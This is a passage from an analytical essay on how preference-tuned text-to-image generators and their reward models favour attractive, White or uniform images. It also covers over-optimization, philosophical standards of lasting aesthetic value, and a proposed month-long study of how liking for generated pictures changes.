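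The bonus supplies part of the missing term by making an image's reward depend on the other images for the same prompt in the same round of training. But someone who types a different prompt every day could still get the same lighting, palette and pose each time, and neither the bonus nor the KL penalty accounts for what that person has already seen.

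## What reward models and tuned generators favour in practice

People usually prefer a tuned generator's images to those it made before tuning. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with a new reward model. Ten annotators compared images from the tuned and untuned versions for 300 prompts, and preferred the tuned version's in 71% of the comparisons.

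In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tuned two inpainting models, which fill in a missing part of a picture. Thirty volunteers compared the results before and after tuning. The tuned FLUX.1 Fill won 45% of the comparisons and tied 40%, while the tuned BrushNet won 40% and tied 43%. Excluding ties, the tuned models won 75% and about 70% of comparisons, respectively.

Tuning can also make images follow the prompt more closely, but this depends on the reward and the method. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested FLUX.1-dev on 600 prompts with specific requirements, such as a number of objects or a line of text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether the images met each requirement. Tuning with the paper's own method raised the overall score from 61.3 to 69.5 out of 100, and the score for rendering text from 32.2 to 47.1. Tuning the same generator on HPSv2,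 an earlier version of the reward model in *HPSv3*, lowered the overall score to 58.8.

Preference tuning is now common among open models. For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett checked the documentation of the 18 open models on Arena's leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had been preference-tuned and three had not. They couldn't tell from the documentation whether the other five had been.

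### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues also tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a good image. They asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated every face, though half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. One group ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference." Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

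The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, because neither could contain generation errors. People tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when asked to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when asked to judge aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger for aesthetics (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity instead reduces the advantage of an attractive face but doesn't remove it. But people rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had already placed first.

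In a study of 47 people, faces that participants found more familiar did not rank significantly higher. This is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't affect votes, because the sample could have been too small to detect a small effect, and feeling that a face is familiar isn't the same as having seen it a known number of times. Participants who took longer over the survey showed less bias toward attractive faces, but this could have been chance.

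To estimate the possible effect on a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues treated groups of images as rival generators and replayed the participants' choices in 10,000 simulated tournaments. Generated faces with an average attractiveness of 67.9 finished about 124 points ahead of real photographs averaging 34.1, which corresponds to winning about 67% of votes on the usual Elo scale. When the real photographs were the more attractive group, at 63.5 against 53.7, they led by only 12 points.

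These matchups are deliberately extreme. A real leaderboard doesn't compare a generator that makes only plain faces with one that makes only attractive ones, and many prompts don't involve faces at all. The simulation shows that a developer could raise a generator's rank by making its faces prettier, but not how much this distorts current rankings.

**Reward models trained on votes show the same bias.** Mannering and colleagues used an editing network on 100 face images to strengthen or weaken one of 40 features at a time, such as makeup, nose shape or attractiveness. They then correlated the strength of each edit with the scores of five reward models.

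| Reward model | Correlation between score and attractiveness | Place among the 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | First |
| PickScore | 0.64 | First |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | First |
| MPS | 0.49 | Tied for first with a pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Fourth |

Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest correlates for CLIP, the network several of these models started from, which suggests that training on votes added the correlation. ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness is weaker, which fits its annotators' instructions to emphasize fidelity and match to the prompt over personal preference. When a language model wrote a detailed caption for each face, the correlation disappeared for ImageReward but remained for the other four models.

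Editing a face to make it more attractive can also change other things, including image quality, so the team scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, which was trained on both real photographs and generated images. Scores and attractiveness correlated at 0.35 in each of two datasets, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

In one example, four reward models scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, above an unattractive one from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, released in 2026. The Stable Diffusion face had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, while the GPT-Image-2 face had no obvious faults.

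Tuning passes the bias on to generators. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. As tuning progressed, a network trained to predict attractiveness rated both generators' faces higher, and the faces became younger and more often female.

### Correcting a score for attractiveness

The same team proposes a simple correction. If S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, the adjusted score is

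adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

The two β values, which have nothing to do with the penalty weight in the tuning objective, come from minimizing

average squared change in the score + λ × mutual information between A and the adjusted score

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and is zero if the two are independent. The weight λ sets how much the correction may change the scores to get closer to independence.

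Mannering and colleagues fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 more from each. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 images scored by HPSv3, it cut the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and all five generators, no correlation above 0.11 remained.

This correction takes little work to apply, but it can't distinguish bias from a real difference in quality. If a generator's attractive faces also have fewer errors, the correction removes part of the credit for having fewer errors. It also depends on a network's attractiveness ratings, which reflect the judgments of the people who labeled its training photographs. The tests measured only scores, so they don't show what a generator tuned on adjusted scores would produce.

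### When the prompt asks for something unattractive

A preference for attractive images becomes a problem when a user wants something else. Mannering and colleagues tested this with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", using the reward model HPSv2.1 and a method called ReNO. ReNO leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise an image starts from, so that the finished image gets a higher score from the reward model.

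The average predicted attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 20 adjustments. For SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The HPSv2.1 score is supposed to reflect how well an image matches its prompt, but it rose as the images moved further from their prompts.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested a wider range of requests. They took 300 captions of ordinary photographs and had an AI model rewrite them to ask for qualities people usually consider undesirable. One rewritten prompt describes a dimly lit street where a faded red bus evokes loneliness and anxiety, and another asks for a table setting too blurry to make out. For each caption, every generator made one image from the original and one from the rewritten prompt. Reward models then had to identify which image better fit the rewritten prompt.

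| Model | Trained on preferences | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 97% |
| CLIP | No | 91% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% |
| MPS | Yes | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% |

Preference training seems to have made reward models worse at this task, where guessing would be right half the time. CLIP and BLIP, which are general networks for matching pictures with text, succeeded at it, so the prompts weren't too complicated. Another AI model supplied the correct answers, which agreed strongly with human judgments.

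The models may rank in this order because their voters judged images under different conditions. Pick-a-Pic's users had written the prompts themselves, while HPDv3's annotators were instructed to look beyond the match to the text. HPSv3 might therefore be predicting its annotators' choices correctly even when it picks the wrong image here. Guo and colleagues similarly attribute the behavior to what developers chose to optimize rather than to a technical failure.

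Some tuned generators also follow these requests poorly. Rewriting prompts to request undesirable qualities lowered the average HPSv3 score by 3.2 points for images from FLUX.1-dev, but by only 1.1 points for images from DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's image for the rewritten prompt fit that prompt no better than its image for the original prompt did.

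Tuning doesn't always make a generator worse at following the rewritten prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made prettier images after tuning on PickScore, with no significant drop in how well it followed them. A FLUX model that the company Krea tuned to its own taste followed them better than FLUX.1-dev did. Scores for Google's Nano Banana fell by 9.4 points, so a generator can make polished images by default and still produce unpleasant ones on request.

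Guo and colleagues also scored famous paintings. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.2 from HPSv3, while polished generated images typically get 10 to 15. This comparison is less informative, because HPSv3 learned mostly from photographs and generated images and may be unreliable on paintings. But as Guo and colleagues point out, a generator tuned on such scores would learn to avoid Munch's style.

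### Race, gender and sexualization

Optimizing an image for a higher score can change the apparent race or gender of the people in it, even if the prompt mentions neither. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman in response to "A photo of a doctor." They then used ReNO to raise the image's score and classified the person's apparent race and gender before and after.

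With HPSv2 as the reward, 89% of images that initially showed non-White people ended up classified as White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Images of White people nearly always stayed that way. Reversing the objective to lower the score left most non-White people non-White, so the changes weren't just a side effect of disturbing the noise.

In two tests, the gender of the people depicted shifted in opposite directions. With ImageReward, more than 39% of images of women became images of men. When Mannering and colleagues optimized 300 faces for HPSv2.1, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male. The tests used different reward models and prompts, so neither shows a general direction.

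Optimizing for PickScore also increased the share of images that an automatic filter classified as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, by about 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Abdel Magid and colleagues measured this using prompts that specified a person's race and gender in an ordinary situation, such as holding a cellphone.

The team also compared scores for sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even with negative prompts such as "dishonest." For prompts about occupations, the reward models tended to score images higher when they showed the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States.

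Scoring people higher when they look typical for a job resembles the preference for typical things that Reber and colleagues explain by processing fluency. But these scores don't show that voters caused the bias. CLIP, which has no preference training, also shifted the people in images toward being White, so reward models built on such networks could inherit part of the effect from captioned images. Isolating the voters' contribution would require collecting votes on the matched images.

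The percentages also come from adjusting the noise that fast generators use to make individual images, not from tuning the generators themselves. But when Mannering and colleagues tuned the small face generator on PickScore, its output changed in a similar way, and many non-White faces became White.

### Reward models with opposite tastes

Shen and colleagues found that tuning a generator on different reward models pushes it in different directions, which suggests that the reward models haven't all learned the same general taste. For each prompt and incomplete picture, they generated 16 completions, scored them with a reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the winner and loser for DPO. They repeated this with nine reward models.

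Tuning on HPSv2 moved results toward bright light, intricate detail and vivid color, while tuning on PickScore moved them toward dim light, simple composition and muted color. The table gives GPT-4's average rating of the results on one set of test images.

| Reward used for tuning | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average ranking by all nine models | 82.2 | 84.6 |

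BrushNet's images were already vivid, and HPSv2 made them too bright and busy, so PickScore suited it better. FLUX.1 Fill made plainer images and benefited more from HPSv2. Averaging the nine rankings worked well for both, presumably because some of the biases cancelled out. However, Shen and colleagues identified the styles by looking at sample images, not by measuring brightness or color, and GPT-4 may have its own biases.

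PickScore appears to favor muted images, which is surprising because Kirstain and colleagues suspected that the Pick-a-Pic voters liked vivid ones. The score may rise with color up to a point and then fall, which would favor more color in a dull set of images and less in an oversaturated one. Ba and colleagues found that PickScore added detail to images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and distorted their colors, which is also hard to reconcile with a general preference for simple pictures.

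Ba and colleagues argue that many reward models undervalue rich detail because they come from networks built to match pictures with text. They approximate CLIP's score as

score ≈ shared information / √(information in the text × information in the image)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and a plain image contains 9, of which 3 match the prompt. The score is 3/√36, or 0.50. A richer image might contain 16 units, of which 3.5 match. It covers the prompt better but scores only 3.5/√64, or 0.44, because most of the added detail isn't in the prompt.

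To test this, the team used language models to enrich 800 short prompts, then generated images from both versions with six generators. Images from the enriched prompts generally got lower scores, but some differences were tiny. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the average PickScore fell from 22.03 to 22.01, and the average ImageReward score fell from 0.96 to 0.91.

In a larger test, Ba and colleagues compared enriched images with images that had won votes in Pick-a-Pic. PickScore rated the enriched image higher in 75% of pairs, HPSv2 in 72%, ImageReward in 58% and CLIP in 53%. Ba and colleagues count the remaining pairs as errors because they assume the enriched image is always better. But nobody voted on these pairs, and people may well have preferred the simpler image in some of them. The enriched images also came from a newer generator, which should have helped them win.

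The better evidence that people like the added detail comes from the tuned generator. Ba and colleagues trained their reward model to rank enriched images highest, and 62% of the time annotators preferred the generator tuned on it to one tuned on PickScore. Detail may have contributed to this result, but other differences between the two generators could also explain it.

### When the score rises and the images get worse

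Over-optimization, also called reward hacking, means raising a reward model's score while the quality the score is meant to measure stays flat or falls. Developers can look for it with a held-out score, which comes from a different reward model not used in the optimization.

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) show this with pictures of animals in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*. They adjusted the starting noise for 500 steps to raise an aesthetic score, and used HPSv2 and ImageReward as held-out scores. With no other constraint, the aesthetic score kept rising while both held-out scores steadily fell, and the images developed cartoon-like artifacts.

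A generator learns to turn random noise into pictures, but optimizing the noise can push it far from the noise used in training. Hwang and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the optimized noise statistically similar to random noise. The aesthetic score rose further with this penalty than without it, and the held-out scores also improved. The KL penalty in preference tuning has a similar purpose, but it limits changes to the generator instead of to the noise used to make one image.

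A held-out score can miss problems that reward models share. When Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and followed the prompts less well, but PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score all rose slightly. Shen and colleagues found that longer tuning on HPSv2 kept improving scores from several reward models while GPT-4's ratings fell. Checking one reward model against another is especially unlikely to reveal a bias toward attractive faces, since most reward models have it.

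Wang and colleagues attribute part of over-optimization to group-relative tuning, which magnifies tiny score differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the resulting advantages for two groups of four images with invented scores.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in a varied group | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Scores in a nearly uniform group | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.302 | 0.303 |
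| Advantage in either group | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The gaps in the first group are 100 times as large, but both groups affect the generator equally. The gaps in the second group may be mostly noise or reflect a small bias, such as a slightly higher score for darker images. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. In their experiments, tuning on the reward model UnifiedReward raised scores but made images unnaturally dark.

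Their alternative, Pref-GRPO, uses a model to compare every pair of images in a group and rewards each image by the share of comparisons it wins. This method raised the prompt-following score from 61.3 to 69.5. It also raised PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score more than any other reward the team tried.

The explanation for this success seems incomplete. If Image 4 beats the other three, Image 3 beats two and Image 2 beats one, the win rates for Images 4 to 1 are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives exactly the advantages in the table. Tiny differences can therefore still have a large effect, although win rates limit the influence of a single image with an extreme score. Some of the improvement may instead come from the comparison model, which judges images differently from the reward models in the other runs.

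Guo and colleagues separately tested Pref-GRPO. When they asked for undesirable qualities, the HPSv3 scores of a FLUX model tuned with it fell by 2.8 points, close to the 3.2-point drop for untuned FLUX.1-dev. So the method improved ordinary images without making the generator much less likely to produce unattractive ones when asked.

### Why tuned images look alike

Tuned generators can make images with similar faces, colors and lighting because voters like that look, because the reward model overvalues it, or because training reduces variety. Some uniformity also exists before tuning. Abdel Magid and colleagues had to search for suitable starting noise partly because generators rarely draw a diverse range of people from a neutral prompt.

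The rankings of real faces are the most direct evidence of voters' taste, since they involve no reward model or generator. If people consistently choose attractive faces, a perfectly accurate reward model will favour them too. More votes of the same kind wouldn't change this preference, but different instructions to voters might reduce it.

Reward-model error is harder to establish, because most tests compare the models with other models. HPSv2 and PickScore have opposite effects on BrushNet, which is good evidence that at least one of them differs from what most people would choose there. HPSv3's poor result on unattractive prompts is less clear evidence of error, since its annotators might have made the same choices. The changes in race and gender could come from voters, the networks the reward models are built on, or both.

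The best evidence for loss of variety comes from the PickScore experiments in *Flow-GRPO*, where diversity collapsed only in the run without a KL penalty. Both runs used the same scores, so voters' taste and errors in PickScore can't explain the difference. ReNO, by contrast, changes one image at a time, so its shift toward White faces shows what the reward favors, not that a generator has lost the ability to make other images.

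Researchers could separate the three causes by asking people to compare a typical tuned image with one that fits the prompt equally well but looks different. If people choose the typical image, the look reflects their taste. If they choose the other image but the reward model scores the typical one higher, the reward model is wrong. If they choose the typical image in every pair but prefer a varied set of 20 images to a uniform one, the uniformity comes from tuning on one image at a time.

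## What lasting value could mean and how it could be measured

Asking people to compare a typical tuned image with a different-looking one would show which look they prefer now, but not which they would still prefer after seeing it for months. To find that out, researchers need a standard of lasting value that doesn't rely only on first impressions. Philosophers have argued about such standards since the eighteenth century, and their proposals lead to different measurements.

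### Practised judges and the test of time

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) argues that some qualities are naturally fitted to please people, but do so reliably only when the viewer has a calm mind and pays proper attention to the work. Hume is responding to the view that beauty exists only in the viewer's mind, so that nobody's feeling about a work can be mistaken. He objects that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton seems as wrong as thinking a molehill is as high as a mountain.

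A first look is usually not enough to judge a work well. Hume describes a "flutter or hurry of thought" during a first reading, when the reader can't yet see how the parts relate. He therefore wants judges to go through an important work more than once and to have practice with works of the same kind. By this standard, voting after two seconds with each image is a poor way to judge the images.

Practice also helps people notice small things, which Hume illustrates with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. A researcher could test judges of generated images similarly by planting small faults, such as a shadow falling in the wrong direction, and checking who notices. This would identify careful viewers, though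 they may still have unusual taste.

Hume's other standard is survival. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, states this test more exactly, drawing partly on the philosopher Anthony Savile, who wrote a book about it in 1982. In Robson's version, a judgment must survive, such as that Homer is a great poet. Suitable critics from different periods must share the judgment and interpret the work in much the same way. Robson considers only judgments that have lasted well over a century.

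We can't infer anything about a work's value from its failure to pass the test. Savile points out that some works are lost or damaged before they can be tested, and Robson adds that critics have systematically underrated works because of the artist's sex, race or class.

Passing the test may not prove much either. Cutting's lecture-hall experiment suggests that exposure alone can change which of two similar paintings people prefer, so a work may survive partly because museums and publishers keep showing it. Critics in different centuries may also have had similar wealth and schooling, so their agreement could reflect the taste of one class. *The Conquest of Time* proposes that art survives by metamorphosis instead of being timeless. If a work's meaning changes over time, its admirers in different periods may be endorsing different things.

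Developers can't wait a century to learn whether an image has lasting value, but they can test a small part of this by checking whether a preference for it holds on several occasions and among people who differ in age, country and education.

### Pleasure and the number of viewings

Aesthetic hedonism is the view that a work's value lies in the pleasure it gives to people who understand it properly. Someone who mistakes a satirical poster for a real advertisement might dislike it, but their dislike wouldn't count against the poster.

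Understanding can change how much people like a picture. In *Reappraising Abstract Paintings after Exposure to Background Information* (Park, Yun and Jeong, 2015), 116 people who hadn't studied art saw each of eight abstract paintings six times, for eight seconds at a time, and learned something new about it between viewings. Their ratings rose significantly after comments by the artist and by a critic. The information always came in the same order, so the critic's comment may have worked only because people had already read the artist's. The comments may also have raised ratings by making the paintings seem important, without helping anyone understand them.

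It is less clear what proper understanding means for a generated image. The prompt may be the nearest thing to an artist's comment, but later viewers usually won't know it.

Hedonism doesn't require pleasure to last. A concert poster that delights people once has done its job, even if they would be sick of it after a hundred viewings. A reasonable way to include both cases is to add up liking over the number of times a person will see the picture:

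value in use = liking at viewing 1 + liking at viewing 2 + … + liking at viewing N

A quick vote measures roughly the right thing for a picture in a social media feed, where N may be 1, but it covers only the first term for a picture on a bedroom wall, where N may be several thousand. A developer who tunes a generator for both uses on first impressions assumes that the later terms would produce the same ranking as the first.

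### How learning could change liking

Brielmann and Dayan (2022), in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, offer a way to predict those later terms. They assume the brain is trying to get better at perceiving the world. On that assumption, a picture is valuable because it is easy to process now and because it prepares the viewer for what they expect to see in future.

The equations appear in their earlier talk, *A computational model of aesthetic value* (2021). The model describes a picture by its features, and the viewer by a probability distribution over features, called the system state. A picture is easy to process if this distribution makes it likely. With a single feature, normal distributions with a variance of 1, and constants left out, the model becomes

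immediate reward: r = −½(s − μ)²

learning: new μ = μ + α(s − μ)

value of the system state: V = −½(T − μ)²

aesthetic value = r + (V after viewing − V before viewing)

Here s is the picture's feature value, μ is the center of what the viewer currently finds easy, and T is the center of what the viewer expects to see in the long run. The learning rate α determines how far each viewing moves μ toward the picture. V is highest when μ matches T, so the last part of the formula adds to a picture's value when viewing it moves μ toward T.

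Suppose a viewer starts at μ = 0, expects a future centered on T = 6, and learns at a rate of 0.2. A simple picture has s = 1 and a difficult one has s = 3. At first viewing, the viewer learns more from the difficult picture (3.42, against 1.18), but it is so hard to process (−4.50, against −0.50) that the simple one scores much higher. The table shows how each picture's value changes if the viewer keeps seeing only that picture. A picture has a value of zero when it is completely familiar and the viewer has nothing left to learn from it.

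| Viewing | Simple picture | Difficult picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.68 | −1.08 |
| 3rd | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| 6th | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 10th | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 20th | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The simple picture was already easy to process, so repetition mostly leaves the viewer with less to learn from it, and the viewer gets bored. The difficult picture becomes easier to process faster than the viewer runs out of things to learn from it, so liking grows until about the sixth viewing. From the seventh viewing onward, the viewer likes the difficult picture more, so a vote at the first viewing would have picked the wrong picture for someone who cares about how it looks by then.

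Adding up the value of an unlimited number of viewings favors the simple picture instead, by 4.1 to 1.0, because the difficult picture's unpleasant start outweighs its small lead later. People who accept the same facts about liking can therefore choose differently if they have different ideas of lasting value. The simple picture suits someone who wants the most pleasure overall, and the difficult one suits someone who wants a picture that is still rewarding at the tenth viewing.

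In this example both pictures also end up at zero, which seems wrong for paintings that people enjoy for decades. This doesn't have to happen in the model if the viewer sees other things between viewings, since those move μ away again and leave the viewer with something to learn from the picture.

According to DFG's *Developing a comprehensive model of aesthetic choice* (2023), the final report on the project behind the model, a simple version of the model can explain both why mere exposure raises liking and why liking later falls. This version also predicted one person's ratings better than other people's ratings did. Its predictions were best when it received the pictures in the order the person had seen them, as expected of a model based on learning.

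Some independent evidence supports the role of learning. Vessel, Frankel and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a Learning Theory of Aesthetic Appeal*, trained 24 people to tell Henri Martin's paintings from Alfred Sisley's. On a later day, people tended to find a painting more appealing if they had rated it as more unique (a correlation of 0.33) and, to a lesser extent, more familiar (0.15). This fits the idea that people like things slightly beyond what they know. The correlations are modest, though, and people rated appeal last, after judging the same paintings three times in other ways.

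The artist and researcher Pepperell (2024), in *Being alive to the world*, objects to the idea that art gives pleasure because viewers succeed in reducing surprise. Some works remain paradoxical however long people look, and he thinks this is why they fascinate. A model based on reducing surprise would not easily explain their appeal, because it predicts that viewers will either learn or get bored.

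A bigger problem with using the model as a standard is that value depends on T, the future the viewer expects. Someone who expects to see thousands of glossy generated portraits would benefit from learning to process them, and under the model, that benefit counts as value whether or not the portraits are any good. The model describes how liking may change, but not whether people ought to like what they do.

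### Asking later or after more viewing

The simplest change to current practice is to ask the same people again after a few weeks. This would average out moods, tiredness and the influence of whatever images came just before. The retest studies suggest that this noise is considerable. But a delay without further viewing doesn't show whether people would grow bored of an image or come to appreciate it more. Bringing people back also costs money, and those who return may differ from those who don't.

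People might also repeat their first answer from memory, which would make their taste look steadier than it is. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, measured this by giving each of 75 photographs a short name, such as Liv or Paul. Fifty people rated the photographs, rated them again, and separately rated them from the names alone. The analysis treats the repeated rating as a combination of memory and a fresh look:

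1/σ²(repeat) = 1/σ²(fresh look) + 1/σ²(memory)

Repeated ratings vary less when people remember their earlier ratings more precisely, and the formula can be used to calculate how much the ratings would have varied without memory. Memory made a large difference when people rated a single image repeatedly, but with nine or more images, correcting for it raised the estimated variance by only about 10%. The repeats took place in one session, so memory should matter even less after several weeks.

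Pombo and colleagues also found that ratings get noisier in larger sets, with variance growing as the 0.15 power of the number of images, so ten times as many images would mean about 41% more variance. The images shown just before the one being rated had no effect on this variance as long as the set was diverse. Researchers should therefore mix images from many prompts instead of showing several versions of one scene in a row.

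Asking people to evaluate the images repeatedly before they vote would go further, and could reveal the kind of growing appreciation that Belke and colleagues found for difficult portraits. This is too slow for a million pairs, but a developer could do it for a few hundred and count how often the winner changes. The developer would need to choose the questions carefully, because asking about symmetry or originality may lead people to value those qualities more.

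Showing each image alone would remove the side-by-side comparison, which can exaggerate differences of degree. The strictest version shows each person only one image, which requires many people. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and two images truly differ by 0.3 points, a researcher would need about 525 people per image for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. People also agree less closely in their ratings than in their votes. A compromise that needs fewer people is to show the images separately over several days and ask for a choice between them only at the end.

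### Asking a different question

Developers could ask people which picture they would keep instead of which one they prefer. Changing the question would cost almost nothing and would direct attention to future use, but people may predict their future enjoyment badly. Giving them a real picture to take home and asking about it later, as in the poster study that Reber and colleagues cite, would provide better evidence but cost much more.

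Recording what people come back to removes the need for predictions. *Ex2Vec* (2023), a model of music listening, uses data on newly released songs. Interest in these songs rose with the first repeats, peaked and then fell. The model describes both listeners and songs by how interest changes with repetition. An image service could similarly record how often people reopen a saved picture. Such records are easy to collect and cover long periods, but liking may have caused the repetition, as it may have in Zajonc's early evidence on exposure.

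Another weakness of votes is that they merge all of a picture's qualities into one answer. Scoring qualities separately would address this. For example, raters could score pleasure and interest, which Graf and Landwehr distinguish in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*. The earlier *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) similarly separates beauty from interest. It proposes that a picture is more beautiful to an observer the more briefly they could describe it given what they already know, so a face close to the observer's mental prototype counts as beautiful but not necessarily as interesting.

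Developers could then see which of the two scores better predicts later liking. Collecting both scores requires at least twice as many answers per image. People who like a picture may also rate it highly on everything, as the AI researchers in Parthasarathy and colleagues' study may have done, and then the extra scores add little information. Someone still has to decide how much each score should count in the single reward used to tune the generator.

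### Asking different people

A panel of trained viewers is the closest practical version of Hume's practised judges. They should notice faults that others miss and be less impressed by effects they have seen many times. Such a panel can agree reasonably well, as the specialists in Chinese painting did, although the graphic designers who judged generated posters agreed much less.

Training can also change what people like. *Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories* (Crolic and Janiszewski, 2023) reports six studies on kinds of music and art that people normally avoid. In the first, 325 people ranked four styles of music. Some then practised imagining a song as background music in a film about their own life, and everyone listened to a song in their third-ranked style. Across the studies, training in this kind of reflection increased appreciation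 of the less preferred styles.

One reading is that training helps people see value they had missed when they hastily disliked a picture. Another is that people can learn to enjoy almost anything by connecting it with their own lives, in which case a trained panel's approval would be weak evidence of a particular picture's value. A comparison that included deliberately poor work could help decide between these readings. A developer should also check whether the panel's choices predict what untrained people like after a month, because otherwise the choices reflect only the panel's own taste.

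Personalized reward models would replace the shared score r(x) in the tuning objective with a separate score r_u(x) for each person u. Because most people cast few votes, a practical method would start from a shared score and add a personal correction. Personalization would help most with pictures such as abstract art, where private taste is strong. The evidence that it can work is fairly good, since Abe and colleagues' models and Brielmann and Dayan's both had some success in predicting individual ratings.

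A personal score requires each person to spend time voting and the system to store a record of their taste. It can also miss lasting value, just as a shared score can. If a user's votes are all first impressions, the model will learn which pictures that user likes at first, and tuning will make the generator produce more of them. Correcting this would require a score such as r_u(x, h), where h is the history of what the person has already seen.

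Easton (2023) proposes something close to this in a thesis on generating sculptures. His theoretical model divides the influences on a person's preference into constant, subjective and transient ones. If the transient influences were kept separate, a generator could use them for a picture that someone will see once and leave them out for one they will live with. Measuring which influences are transient would still require people to view the same pictures repeatedly.

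### A month of conversations with a chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment of this kind on chatbots, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking AI, meaning chatbots that joke, claim to have feelings and show a personal interest in the user. They made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting its internal activity by different amounts.

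The team randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to these versions and asked them to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After their conversations, 1,996 of them rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. In a second experiment, 1,506 other people had only one conversation each, followed by a survey a month later.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to the cold versions. People voting in the first session would, on average, have picked the versions that still led in the twentieth, but the advantage would have looked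 nearly three times as large as it later was.

By contrast, people found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this hardly changed during the month. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 1.9 points per week, and grew faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less. If they are right, data on what people keep or return to can be misleading, because people may go back to something they enjoy less and less.

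These findings about chatbots are not evidence about images, because a chatbot answers back and seems to care about the user, and a picture does neither. But the study design, which used random assignment, many short sessions spread over a month, and separate measures of appeal and usefulness, would transfer well.

### A study of the same pictures over a month

A similar study of images could test whether votes reflect lasting quality, appeal that wears off, or the taste of one group. Researchers would first ask a separate set of young adults, the group that dominates current datasets, to vote on many pairs of generated images. They would keep 120 pairs in which one image won about 70% of the first-look votes. In half of these pairs, both images would come from the same generator, one made before preference tuning and the other after. Some of the losing images should have visible faults,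 so that researchers can report the results for faults and for style separately.

Each participant would then receive 12 of these pairs, all from different prompts.

| Group | People | Day 1 | Next four weeks | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay only | 600 young adults | Vote | See none of the pictures | Vote again |
| Viewing | 600 young adults | Vote | See each picture alone for 10 seconds every weekday | Vote again |
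| Viewing, other population | 600 people over 60 from several countries | Vote | Same as the viewing group | Vote again |
| Viewing without a first vote | 300 young adults | No vote | Same as the viewing group | Vote |

Viewing 24 pictures for 10 seconds each would take four minutes a day. Both pictures in a pair would appear equally often, so familiarity couldn't favor either one, and boredom with the task should affect both. The last group would show whether voting on the first day makes people stick to their choice.

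The main measure is the share of votes for the image that won among the earlier voters. Using each participant's own first choice would be misleading, because some of those choices are accidental and would lose support by day 28 even if nobody's taste had changed.

| What first votes mainly reflect | Delay only, day 28 | Viewing group, day 28 | Other population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting quality | About 70% | About 70% or higher | About 70% on both days |
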